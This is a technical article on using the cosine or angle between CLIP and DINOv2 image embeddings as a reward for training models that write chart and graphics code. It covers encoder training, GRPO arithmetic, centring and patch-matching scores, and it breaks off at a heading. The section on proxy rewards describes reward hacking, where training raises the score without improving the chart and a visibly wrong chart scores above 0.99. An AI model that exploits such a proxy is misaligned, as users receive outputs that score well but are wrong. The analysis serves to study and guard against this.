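# Angular distance between image embeddings as a training signal: what it measures and where it fails

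## Embeddings, angles and rewards

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, a vector called the picture's embedding. The angle between two embeddings serves as a measure of how alike the pictures are, and it is small for near-duplicates and large for unrelated scenes. Researchers have used this measure for years to search image collections and to grade the output of generative models. A growing number now also train generative models on it, adjusting the generator to make the angle smaller.

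In chart reproduction, for example, a model receives a picture of a chart and writes a Python program, which a sandbox runs to draw a second chart. A fixed encoder then embeds both charts. The reward, which is the number that training tries to raise, is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. This reward doesn't require comparing programs line by line, which helps because many different programs draw the same chart. *CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this cosine as one of two terms in its reward.

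Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, trained chart-coding models on a similarity score from DINO, a family of encoders described below. This raised the models' benchmark scores. But they also show a redrawn chart that scored above 0.99 (a cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees), although its colour bar, bubble positions and y-axis were all wrong. The list of errors comes from the reward model they propose as a replacement, so they are not neutral judges, but anyone can check a misplaced bubble against the original. Such a high score is partly explained by what the encoders were trained to do.

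### Encoders and their tokens

Most encoders in this work are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares (14 pixels on a side in DINOv2), turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which every vector takes in information from the others. The output vector for each square is called a patch token, and it still corresponds to that square's place in the image. The network also processes one extra vector that isn't tied to any place, the CLS token (short for "class"). *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the CLS token's output as an aggregate representation of the whole input.

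For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest DINOv2 model produces one CLS token and 256 patch tokens, each with 1,536 numbers, for a total of close to 400,000. Comparing two images by their CLS tokens reduces all of that to one cosine. The patch tokens may well encode that a bubble has moved even when the angle between the CLS tokens hardly changes.

### What CLIP's training compares

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear projection into a shared space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine between every image embedding and every text embedding. This gives a square table of about a billion cosines, with the real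 pairs on the diagonal. The loss measures how well the cosines identify the text that came with each image, and the image that came with each text, among all those in the batch. Training raises the cosines on the diagonal and lowers the rest. The only alteration to the images is a random square crop.

Before the multiple-choice step, the program multiplies every cosine by a learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, if the right caption's cosine is 0.05 higher than a wrong caption's, the right caption is about 150 times as probable (e to the fifth power). Adding the same constant to all the cosines in the table would not change the loss. Training therefore determines how captions rank for a given image, and by what margin, and it can reach a low loss with cosines well below 1.

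CLIP's training loss compares images with captions but not with other images, so the image-to-image cosine that a chart reward needs is a by-product. Two images with similar captions still tend to end up near each other, because each moves towards neighbouring text embeddings. But this only loosely constrains the angle between them. If two images each lie 40 degrees from the same caption, the angle between them can be anything from 0 to 80 degrees. Few captions mention where a bubble sits on a y-axis, so the loss also does little to make the image encoder record it.

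### What DINOv2's training compares

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained on 142 million images without text. They used two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The program takes several crops or otherwise altered versions of each image, some large and some small, and gives different ones to the two networks. Each network has an output head, a small extra network used only in training, which converts its CLS token into scores against a long list of "prototypes" that work like unnamed categories. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Gradients change only the student; the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

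A network could satisfy this loss by giving every image the same output. The teacher's side therefore includes a balancing step across the batch to counter this collapse.

A second loss applies to the patch tokens. The program hides some of the squares from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to match the teacher's output for the hidden squares, again through a separate head. To do so, it must use the surrounding squares to infer what is hidden, so the patch tokens come to carry information about their neighbourhood.

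Both losses are computed from the output of a head, and neither contains the cosine between two CLS tokens. According to a table in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the older model's head narrows to 256 numbers before the comparison with about 128,000 prototypes. Any continuous map from 1,536 numbers to 256 sends many different inputs to the same output, so two CLS tokens can match perfectly under the loss and still have a nonzero angle between them.

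A smaller term, the KoLeo regulariser, does act on the embeddings themselves. It scales them to length one, finds each embedding's nearest neighbour in the batch and pushes the two apart. For vectors of length one, distance and angle grow together, so this term directly affects the cosines between different images. But it only spreads the embeddings out, whether or not the neighbours show similar things. Siméoni and colleagues kept the regulariser in DINOv3 with a weight of 0.1 and added Gram anchoring, a loss that trains cosines directly by keeping the pairwise similarities among one image's patch tokens close to those in an earlier version of the network. This loss does not directly train the cosines between two images that a reward uses.

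Encoders of this kind can be trained without prototype scores. Wu and colleagues removed them and trained the student's normalised features to lie close to the teacher's, which for vectors of length one is equivalent to raising their cosine similarity. They added a separate term to prevent collapse and report features at least as good on downstream tasks such as image classification. In encoders trained with prototype scores, training shapes the cosine only indirectly, but the cosine is often still useful. Oquab and colleagues used cosine similarity between a self-supervised encoder's embeddings to gather images for DINOv2's training set, and they judged the retrieved neighbours good on inspection. However, finding about four close matches in a large collection is easier than ranking 64 nearly identical attempts at one chart.

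### Rewards, groups and the KL penalty

A user of a chart-coding system wants a chart that matches the original in everything a reader would check: layout, axes, labels and numbers. No program computes this match directly, so engineers use a proxy reward, a computable measure that usually correlates with it. The embedding cosine is one of several proxies, and the others have flaws too. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) shows a chart with overlapping text that gets a full score from a rule-based reward, which extracts the text, colours, layout and chart type from the code and compares them with the original's.

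Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy without raising the quality it stands for. It does not require intent, although the term suggests otherwise, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent regardless of why they scored well.

Most recent work on code for charts and graphics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, applied it to models that write SVG, a text format for drawings. In one step of their training, the model receives 32 images and writes 64 programs for each, a total of 2,048 rollouts. A renderer draws every program, and a reward function scores each drawing against its original. A program's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 64 programs for the same image. Training makes programs with a positive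 advantage more probable and programs with a negative one less probable. GRPO is a variant of an older method, PPO, which uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains that GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose four attempts at one chart score cosines of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.89. Their mean is 0.95, so the advantages are +0.04, +0.02, 0 and −0.06. Zheng and colleagues standardise the rewards by also dividing by the group's spread, which gives roughly +1.1, +0.5, 0 and −1.6. If the model improves and the cosines become 0.999, 0.997, 0.995 and 0.989, the standardised advantages are the same. With the cosine as the only reward, differences in the third decimal place would therefore steer training as strongly as differences in the second did before. It is doubtful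 that a gap of 0.002 between two DINO scores still has anything to do with the correctness of a chart, since a visibly wrong one can score above 0.99.

Two mechanisms limit how far training moves the model. The first is clipping, which uses the ratio of each rollout's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no gain. Clipping restrains a single update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

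The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. It measures how much more probable the trained model's outputs have become, on average and on a logarithmic scale, than they were under a frozen copy of the starting model. This figure is multiplied by a coefficient, which Zheng and colleagues set to 0.02, and subtracted from the objective. Rodriguez and colleagues say the penalty is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. The penalty contains no information about charts, so it is the same for a change that exploits the encoder as for an equally large change that improves the drawing. It can therefore slow reward hacking but does not distinguish it from progress.

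### From evaluation to training

Embedding similarity was used as a reward before CLIP. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Image Captioning with Embedding Reward* (2017) trained a captioning model on the similarity between an image's features and the sentence the model produced, measured in a shared embedding space. That space was built for the purpose from the same image-sentence pairs as the captioning task. CLIP later provided a general-purpose embedding model that anyone could download.

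The first prominent use of CLIP's cosine as a score was in evaluation. *CLIPScore* (2021) scored captions by the cosine between the caption and image embeddings, multiplied by 2.5 and with negative values set to zero. It needed no human-written captions for comparison, yet it matched human judgements better than the established measures that relied on them. It used the image-to-text cosine, which CLIP's training optimises.

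*DreamBooth* (2022) compares generated images with real ones to evaluate a method that teaches an image generator a particular subject, such as one person's dog, from a few photographs. The evaluation had to establish whether the generated dog was still that dog. CLIP-I is the average cosine between CLIP embeddings of generated and real images. The DINO score is the same average with embeddings from the original DINO, and it followed human ratings of subject fidelity more closely. *BLIP-Diffusion* (2023) repeats the caution that a model can score high on both by merely copying its training photographs, so evaluators should read them together with CLIP-T, the cosine between the embeddings of the image and the prompt. This flaw matters more in training, where copying would earn a high reward if CLIP-I or DINO were the only reward.

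By 2025 these similarities had become training rewards for models that write visual code, though few of these systems use the cosine alone. Rodriguez and colleagues combined pixel error, a penalty on long programs and DreamSim, a similarity score that joins features from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They say they were the first to use online reinforcement learning to turn images back into code. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025) compared several encoders, including DINOv2, as the source of a visual reward for charts. *REChart* (2026) applied the idea to chart editing. Its reward compares an embedding of the edited chart with an embedding of the original chart together with the editing instruction, and adds separate scores for the code and the chart's structure.

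The score can train a model in two ways, as a gradient or as a reward. An encoder is differentiable, so the gradient of the cosine gives the small change to each pixel that would raise it fastest. If every step from the generator's parameters to the pixels is also differentiable, training can follow that gradient back to the parameters. DiffVG, a renderer for vector graphics, makes this possible for drawings described by a small set of continuous quantities. It is not possible for a language model that writes SVG or Python, because the model outputs discrete tokens and a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token.

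The other route is a sampled reward, as in GRPO, which treats the renderer and encoder as a black box and uses only the resulting score. This also works for image generators. *Improving Visual Representation Alignment Generation with GRPO* (2026) rewards an image generator for the cosine between its own intermediate features, after a linear projection, and DINOv2's embeddings. Sampled rewards are more general than gradients but give less information, since a rollout returns a single number for a whole program while a gradient gives a direction for every pixel. This is one reason Rodriguez and colleagues drew 64 rollouts for each image. In their tests, results kept improving as the number of rollouts rose.

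## Computing the score from two embeddings

Gradients and sampled rewards both start from the same calculation on two vectors. Let u be the embedding of the generated image and v the embedding of the reference image, the picture that the output should match. The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors, |u| and |v|, gives the cosine similarity:

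cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The angular distance is the angle θ between the two embeddings, which is the arccosine of their cosine similarity. Papers give it in degrees, in radians or as a fraction of 180 degrees. Training code often uses the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, instead. It can also scale both vectors to length one and use the squared Euclidean distance between them, which equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

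| Cosine similarity | Angle | Angle as a fraction of 180° | 1 − cosine | Squared distance between unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.144 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.101 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

For small angles, the cosine distance 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2, with θ in radians. Raising the cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore cuts the cosine distance to a tenth but the angle only to about a third. The angle also obeys the triangle inequality, which the cosine distance does not. For three directions in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.23 for each 40-degree step but 0.83 for the whole 80 degrees, which is more than the sum of the two steps.

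All of these measures rank image pairs in the same order, because each one always rises or always falls as the angle grows. Parupudi (2026) checked this on 19 text encoders and seven datasets in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. Cosine and angular similarity had the same rank correlation with the datasets' labels to within 0.0002. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect which of several outputs is picked as the best.

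The choice between cosine and angle can matter when a program averages several scores. Suppose one output matches two reference images with cosines of 1.00 and 0.78, and another matches them with 0.90 and 0.90. The second output scores better on average cosine (0.90 against 0.89), but the first scores better on average angle (19 degrees against 26). The choice also affects gradients and the spacing of rewards.

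### The gradient near the target

To raise the cosine fastest, u should turn towards v. Write û and v̂ for the two vectors scaled to length one. Moving u along its own direction changes its length but not its angle, so the useful part of v̂ is what remains after subtracting its component along û. The gradient of the cosine with respect to u is:

(v̂ − cos θ û) / |u|

The vector in brackets is at right angles to u and has length sin θ. The formula divides it by |u| because a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The gradient's length is therefore sin θ / |u|. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula, and *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) had already shown that the gradient is at right angles to the embedding.

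The gradient shrinks as the output approaches its target, because sin θ goes to zero with the angle. For |u| = 1, the gradient's length is 0.44 at a cosine of 0.90 and 0.045 at a cosine of 0.999.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the angle is the cosine's gradient divided by −sin θ, so its length stays at 1/|u| for every angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. At zero the gradient is undefined, because turning in any direction increases the angle equally and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Close to zero, steps of a fixed size jump back and forth across the target. Code that differentiates through the arccosine can return an invalid number when the cosine reaches 1, so programmers usually cap the cosine slightly below 1.

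Draganov and colleagues also showed that each step at right angles to an embedding lengthens it, by Pythagoras' theorem, and that longer embeddings turn more slowly. Their result concerns embeddings that training moves directly. When the encoder is fixed, training changes the pixels and the encoder determines how the embedding changes, so the embedding's length need not grow, though it still divides the gradient.

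The cosine also discards any information in an embedding's length. Draganov and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that images from a different set, CIFAR-100, got shorter embeddings. If a chart encoder behaved the same way, a strange-looking render might have an unusually short embedding, but the cosine would not reflect that. Both kinds of encoder used cosine-based losses, so the finding may not apply to DINOv2.

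### The spacing of rewards in a group

A GRPO reward needs no gradient through the encoder, but the choice between cosine and angle still affects training because it changes the spacing of the rewards. Suppose four rollouts have the cosines in the table above, and we standardise the rewards using the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. The cosines have a mean of 0.960 and a standard deviation of 0.039. The angles have a mean of 13.7 degrees and a standard deviation of 9.0 degrees. The angular reward is the negative angle, so a smaller angle gives a higher reward.

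| Cosine | Angle | Advantage with the cosine as reward | Advantage with the negative angle as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | −1.53 | −1.35 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Both columns rank the rollouts in the same order, but replacing the cosine with the angle widens the gap between the best two from 0.23 to 0.62 and narrows the gap between the worst two from 1.28 to 0.85. The cosine mostly trains the model to avoid the worst rollout, while the angle puts more weight on distinguishing a good rollout from a very good one.

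Using the angle helps only if the encoder can correctly tell apart images close to the target. A wrong chart can have a cosine above 0.99, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 may reflect a change in font or line width while a bubble remains misplaced. The angle would reward that rise more strongly than the cosine would. Further from the target, the choice between them hardly matters. For cosines of 0.50, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.60, the advantages computed from the angle and from the cosine differ by less than 0.02.

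Standardising cancels any constant added to the rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them. The cosine, the negative cosine distance and the negative squared distance therefore give identical advantages. Likewise, an angle gives the same advantages in degrees as in radians. If a program only subtracts the mean, the scale still matters, and the negative squared distance gives advantages twice as large as the cosine's.

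An output that fails to render also needs a reward, and that reward affects how far apart the advantages of the valid outputs are. *IR4RL* (2026), which trains a model to write drawings in TikZ, a graphics language for LaTeX documents, gives blank or malformed drawings −1. *ThinkWorld* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a robot-control model, scores malformed outputs 0.05 below the lowest score in their group. For example, suppose a group has three valid rollouts with cosines of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and one failure. With the failure at −1, the valid rollouts get standardised advantages of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63. With the failure at 0.85, they get −0.43, 0.52 and 1.28. The very low value teaches the model to produce valid output, but it makes the valid rollouts' advantages nearly equal despite their differences in quality.

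### When rescaling changes the angle

This arithmetic takes the embeddings as given. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that some models can fit their data equally well with embeddings that have quite different angles. They studied linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

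Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. The predictions don't change, because every dot product between a user and an item stays the same. For example, a user at (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the original items. After the change, the user is at (2/3, 1) and has the same dot products with the new item vectors. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the two items are unrelated or closely alike.

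Whether the training objective determines unique cosines depends on its regulariser, the term that keeps the learned numbers small. Steck and colleagues compared two. One penalises only the product of the two learned matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In the extreme case of a full-rank model, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero. The other regulariser penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, which determines the solution up to rotation. Rotation does not change angles, so the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

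Steck and colleagues expected similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any. The same rescaling would at least change CLIP's loss, because CLIP scales every embedding to length one before taking the dot product. For example, an image and a caption that both have the embedding (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. Tripling the image's first coordinate and dividing the caption's by three gives (3, 1) and (1/3, 1), which have the same dot product as before but a cosine of 0.6. Training on the cosine is one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest. But CLIP is trained on the cosine between an image and a text, while a visual reward uses the cosine between two images.

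Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that the image-text cosines determine the image-image ones. A single caption doesn't determine the angle between two images, as in the earlier example of two images that each lie 40 degrees from one caption. In a plane, an image 40 degrees from one caption can lie on either side of it, and its angle to another caption determines which side. In d dimensions, d known captions are enough to determine each image's direction, provided that none of their embeddings is a linear combination of the others, because the image's cosines with them form a system of d linear equations with one solution.

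The paper's appendix drops the assumption that the caption embeddings are known. It factorises the whole table of image-text cosines, which gives the image embeddings up to an unknown d-by-d matrix, and then requires every image embedding to have length one. This gives one equation per image, with d(d + 1)/2 unknowns in total, or 131,328 for d = 512. CLIP has far more training pairs than that, 400 million, so the solution is unique for a typical table.

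Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *IsoCLIP*. They derived the loss's gradient for one image and found a pull towards the image's caption, plus a term that involves only the image itself and keeps its embedding's length normalised. Nothing in the gradient directly pulls similar images together. Both results can hold, because the image-text cosines may completely determine the image-image cosines even though no part of training adjusted them to make image comparisons accurate.

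Researchers disagree about why CLIP often retrieves images poorly when it compares them with one another. *Cross the Gap* (2025) attributes this to the lack of an image-image loss in CLIP's training. It reports that converting a query image into a text embedding helps ordinary CLIP models but does little for SLIP, a variant that also trains on pairs of altered images. Herzog and Wang repeated an easy test, retrieving photographs of cats and dogs, with encoders trained without captions. One of these, DINOv2, scored 81.8 out of 100 in mean average precision, a standard retrieval measure, while CLIP scored 87.1. Low image-to-image scores are therefore not unique to CLIP, though Herzog and Wang say this does not rule out misalignment.

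Both camps improve retrieval by removing some directions from the embeddings before taking the cosine. Magistri and colleagues remove the directions at the extremes of CLIP's projection matrices. Herzog and Wang keep the directions along which the names of object classes vary most, which raised one CLIP model's average from 41.6 to 49.0 but made retrieval by weather and by time of day slightly worse on driving scenes. For a reward, this trade-off matters more than the dispute over causes, because the right weighting of directions depends on the comparison, and a plain cosine uses whatever weighting training produced.

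DINOv2 is closer to the recommender models in one respect, because its main losses act on the output of a head that begins with a linear layer. If the network tripled one coordinate of the CLS token and that layer divided the matching weights by three, the head's output would be the same. The KoLeo term, which spreads the length-one embeddings apart, would change, and so would any penalty on the size of the weights. These terms restrict the rescaling, but neither restriction is based on what the images show. This argument covers only what the losses allow, so it doesn't show that DINOv2's coordinates are badly scaled. Oquab and colleagues retrieved good neighbours by cosine, which suggests that such embeddings can work well in practice.

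### Shared offsets and centring

High cosines can also come from a component that all embeddings share. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the shared part, (3, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The original score of 0.9 therefore shows only that both vectors belong to the same collection.

Centring removes an offset that the embeddings share. A program averages the embeddings of a collection of images, subtracts that average from the two embeddings u and v, and then computes the cosine. The result depends on the collection. For example, subtracting the average embedding of photographs doesn't remove what chart embeddings have in common, which would require the average embedding of charts. The average should stay fixed during training, because an average over the model's own outputs would move as the model changes.

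In a simple case, the offset only compresses the scale. Suppose each embedding is the sum of the shared vector, which has length 3 as above, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If s is the cosine between two individual parts, the cosine between the full embeddings is 0.9 + 0.1s, so the range from −1 to 1 shrinks to the range from 0.8 to 1. GRPO's standardisation reverses this compression exactly. The compression still matters when the score is compared with a fixed pass mark or added to another reward, where the compressed term would have little influence on the sum.

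When the individual parts differ in length, centring can reverse a ranking. For example, with a reference of (3, 1, 0), the outputs (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0.5, 0.5) have plain cosines of 0.965 and 0.975, so the second ranks higher. After centring, the cosines are 1 and 0.71, and the first ranks higher. Its individual part points the same way as the reference's but is twice as long. Whether the extra length should count as an error depends on what the second coordinate encodes.

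*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) compared frames of robot videos using DINOv3 and found compressed scores: the similarities barely changed as the frames moved further apart in time. It concluded that DINOv3 is unsuitable for a similarity reward and proposed its own encoder. But it also found slightly better discrimination at longer intervals. Standardisation would enlarge such small differences, but they would still be of little use if irrelevant changes in the image moved the score just as much.

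Herzog and Wang show that the level of the cosines is a poor guide to quality. Removing directions from CLIP's image embeddings lowered the cosines between images, and adding back the average of the removed part raised them again, but performance hardly differed between the two versions. Parupudi's results for text encoders suggest that the problem is more serious when a few directions hold an unusually large share of the variation. In the nine of 19 encoders where this was true, the best alternative measure beat the cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. Projecting out the dominant directions recovered most of the cosine's lost performance. Image encoders may behave differently, but anyone can run the same check on them before training.

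CLIP places image embeddings in one region of the shared space and text embeddings in another, a separation called the modality gap. Two images therefore usually have a higher cosine than an image and its own caption. *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that outputs from the image generator FLUX.1 Kontext had an average cosine of 0.781 with the reference images and 0.283 with the prompts. Because of the modality gap, these figures do not mean that the outputs matched the images nearly three times as well as they matched the prompts.

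CLIP's loss permits such a gap. Suppose we take embeddings without a gap, shrink them all by the same factor, and add one constant coordinate to all images and a different one to all texts. With suitable constants, every image-text cosine halves, so 0.6 becomes 0.3, while an image-image cosine s becomes 0.5 + 0.5s, so 0.6 becomes 0.8. Doubling the learned scale that multiplies the image-text cosines, if its cap allows, restores the original loss exactly. The ranking of image pairs by cosine also stays the same. This is consistent with Herzog and Wang's proof because the proof starts from fixed image-text cosines, and here those cosines change.

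An image-image loss does not close the gap either. Like CLIP, SigLIP is trained on image-text pairs. SigLIP 2 adds a loss on images alone, but Herzog and Wang found nearly identical gaps in the two encoders. A reward that adds an image-image cosine to an image-text cosine should therefore first put them on a common scale, for example by standardising each within the group.

### One vector or many patches

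So far u and v have each represented a whole image, which can be done with a CLS token or the average of the patch tokens. Averaging discards position, since rearranging the vectors leaves their average unchanged. It can also magnify the effect of a shared offset, because individual differences partly cancel while the common part remains. If 256 patches each had the offset of length 3 from the earlier example and unrelated individual parts of length 1, the averages for two unrelated images would have a cosine of about 0.9996. Real patches are not that independent, so the effect is smaller in practice.

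A program can instead compare each output patch with the reference patch in the same place and average the cosines. This penalises displacement, but an error in one small area still barely changes the average. If one patch in 256 drops from a cosine of 1 to 0.2, the average falls by 0.003. Liu and colleagues describe this problem, saying that coarse global similarity hides errors in individual elements, and they ask for a reward sensitive to local detail. Comparing by position can also be too strict. A correct chart shifted sideways by the width of one patch may score lower on almost every patch.

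Kim and colleagues give more weight to the patches that matter for their task. Their robot model writes a short motion plan and predicts the DINOv3 patch features of the camera image one second later. The reward compares this prediction with the real image's features. It is the mean of two averages over the patches, one uniform and one weighted by how much each patch changed between the current frame and the real future frame. Patches at or below the median change get a weight of 0.2, and the weight rises linearly to 1 at the 90th percentile.

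The weighting helps because, in their measurements, removing the motion plan lowered the average cosine by 0.018 over all patches but by 0.071 over the quarter with the most motion. The boost from the formula is moderate. If the patches between the median and the 90th percentile have an average weight of 0.6, the most changed tenth accounts for about 16 per cent of the score instead of 10. The weights come only from recorded frames, so the model cannot raise its reward by changing them.

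Wang and colleagues use a measure that lets patches match across positions. They call it structural DINO, or sDINO. For n patch tokens g₁ to gₙ in the generated image and m patch tokens r₁ to rₘ in the reference, the formula is:

sDINO = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, rⱼ)

The score is the average cosine similarity between each generated patch and its best match anywhere in the reference. Wang and colleagues use it to evaluate generated pictures of a given subject, not as their training reward. It combines patches differently from their ordinary DINO score, and it also uses the small DINOv2 model on the subject's area alone, whereas the ordinary score uses the base-sized model on the full image.

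*IR4RL* matches patches in both directions. Its reward, Self-Sim, uses the Earth Mover's Distance d, which is the smallest total dissimilarity possible when pairing off the content of one set of patches with that of the other. The reward is 1 − 2 tanh(d), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches −1 as d grows.

A toy example shows how these scores differ. The reference has four patches, A, B, C and D, whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other, and X is a patch unlike any of them. Self-Sim weights each patch equally, and the penalty for pairing two patches is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

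| Score | B A D C (rearranged) | A B C X (one patch wrong) | A A A A (one patch repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the averaged patches | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Position by position | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| sDINO | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Best match for each reference patch | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Self-Sim | 1 | 0.51 | −0.27 |

The sDINO formula gives the rearranged image a perfect score because it ignores the order of the patches. It also gives a perfect score to four copies of A, because every generated patch has a match and the formula doesn't require B, C or D to appear. Reversing the formula, so that each reference patch is paired with its best match in the output, would penalise missing content but not extra content. Self-Sim penalises both, but it also gives the rearranged image a perfect score.

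Matching parts of an image regardless of their position helps when a dog changes pose, since the ear should still match the ear after the head has turned, but it is a flaw for bar charts, where swapping two bars changes the data.

These weaknesses are less severe with real patch tokens, because each token carries information about its position and surroundings as well as its own square. A token for a wheel attached to a bicycle differs from one for the same wheel alone on a blank background, and an image of four wheels would not produce four exact copies of the original wheel's token. Moving a bar changes its token and often its neighbours' tokens. But the best-match rule always uses the closest match available, so the penalty for a misplaced or missing part depends entirely on how strongly the encoder records context.

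## Choosing an encoder: what CLIP and DINOv2 notice and overlook

The score can only reflect differences that the encoder captures in its vectors, however a program combines them. An encoder is invariant to a property if changing that property leaves the embedding nearly the same. Some invariance is useful. A reward for pictures of one particular dog should not depend on the dog's pose, and a reward for chart code should probably not depend on slight differences in font. But if the encoder is invariant to a property the user wants to check, training on the score will not correct errors in that property.

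### Where invariances come from

CLIP's invariances come mostly from its captions. Details that captions don't mention can survive in the embedding, because the loss doesn't penalise them as long as the cosines with the captions stay right, but nothing in training gives them much weight. Training does give weight to colour, because captions often name colours and CLIP's training never alters the colours of the images.

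DINOv2's invariances come from the image alterations its designers chose, because the student network is trained to match the teacher network's output for a differently altered version of the same image. Wu and colleagues explain that the features of any large enough crop should then contain information about all the relevant objects in the image. An object appears at different positions and sizes in different crops, so matching the outputs also favours invariance to position and scale. Training also involves changing the colours of crops and blurring some of them, which favours invariance to exact shades and sharpness. None of these alterations rotates the image, so they do not train invariance to rotation.

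The embedding that a reward uses may be less invariant than the training recipe suggests, because DINOv2's head can discard a colour or position that the CLS token still contains. The recipe therefore gives reasonable guesses about what changes the angle, but only measurements can confirm them.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that look different but have similar CLIP embeddings. The images came from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images. The paper calls a pair CLIP-blind if its cosine is above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees) in one of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-L-14, and below 0.6 (more than about 53 degrees) in a DINOv2 model of the same size class.

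The researchers inspected the pairs, noted which visual detail differed, and wrote 300 questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the differences are easy for people to see. Guessing would get both questions right for 25% of the pairs, and most of the multimodal language models tested scored below that. Those models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date.

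GPT-4 then sorted the questions into nine kinds of difference. For each kind, the researchers assembled 15 pairs of captioned images and tested whether ten CLIP-type models could match the images to their captions. A pair counted as a success only if the model matched both images correctly, so independent guesses would again succeed 25% of the time.

| Kind of difference | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14, 224-pixel images | Best of the ten models |
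|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Written text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% |
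| Average | 19.3% | 39.3% |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data helped only with colour and state. But the test is so small that one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points. On colour, the 224-pixel version of the OpenAI model scored 53.3% and the 336-pixel version scored 20.0%. The scores also depend on the cosine between an image and a caption, whereas a chart reward uses the cosine between two images. The direct evidence about that cosine comes from how the test pairs were selected. CLIP gave them cosines above 0.95, though people could easily tell the images apart.

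A pair entered the collection only if CLIP rated its images as similar and DINOv2 did not. This excluded pairs that both encoders confuse, such as a misplaced bubble that leaves both cosines above 0.99, and pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. The collection therefore can't show what both encoders miss or establish that DINOv2 is better overall. The same bias affects a later experiment in the paper, in which a multimodal model answered these questions better with DINOv2 features mixed in. The researchers had chosen the questions' images because DINOv2 separates them.

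We also can't tell from a low DINOv2 cosine alone which difference between the images caused it. Two photographs of dogs facing opposite ways usually have different backgrounds, which alone might account for the 53 degrees. To test whether direction affects the angle, one would have to mirror the dog and change nothing else.

### The argument that CLIP must fail

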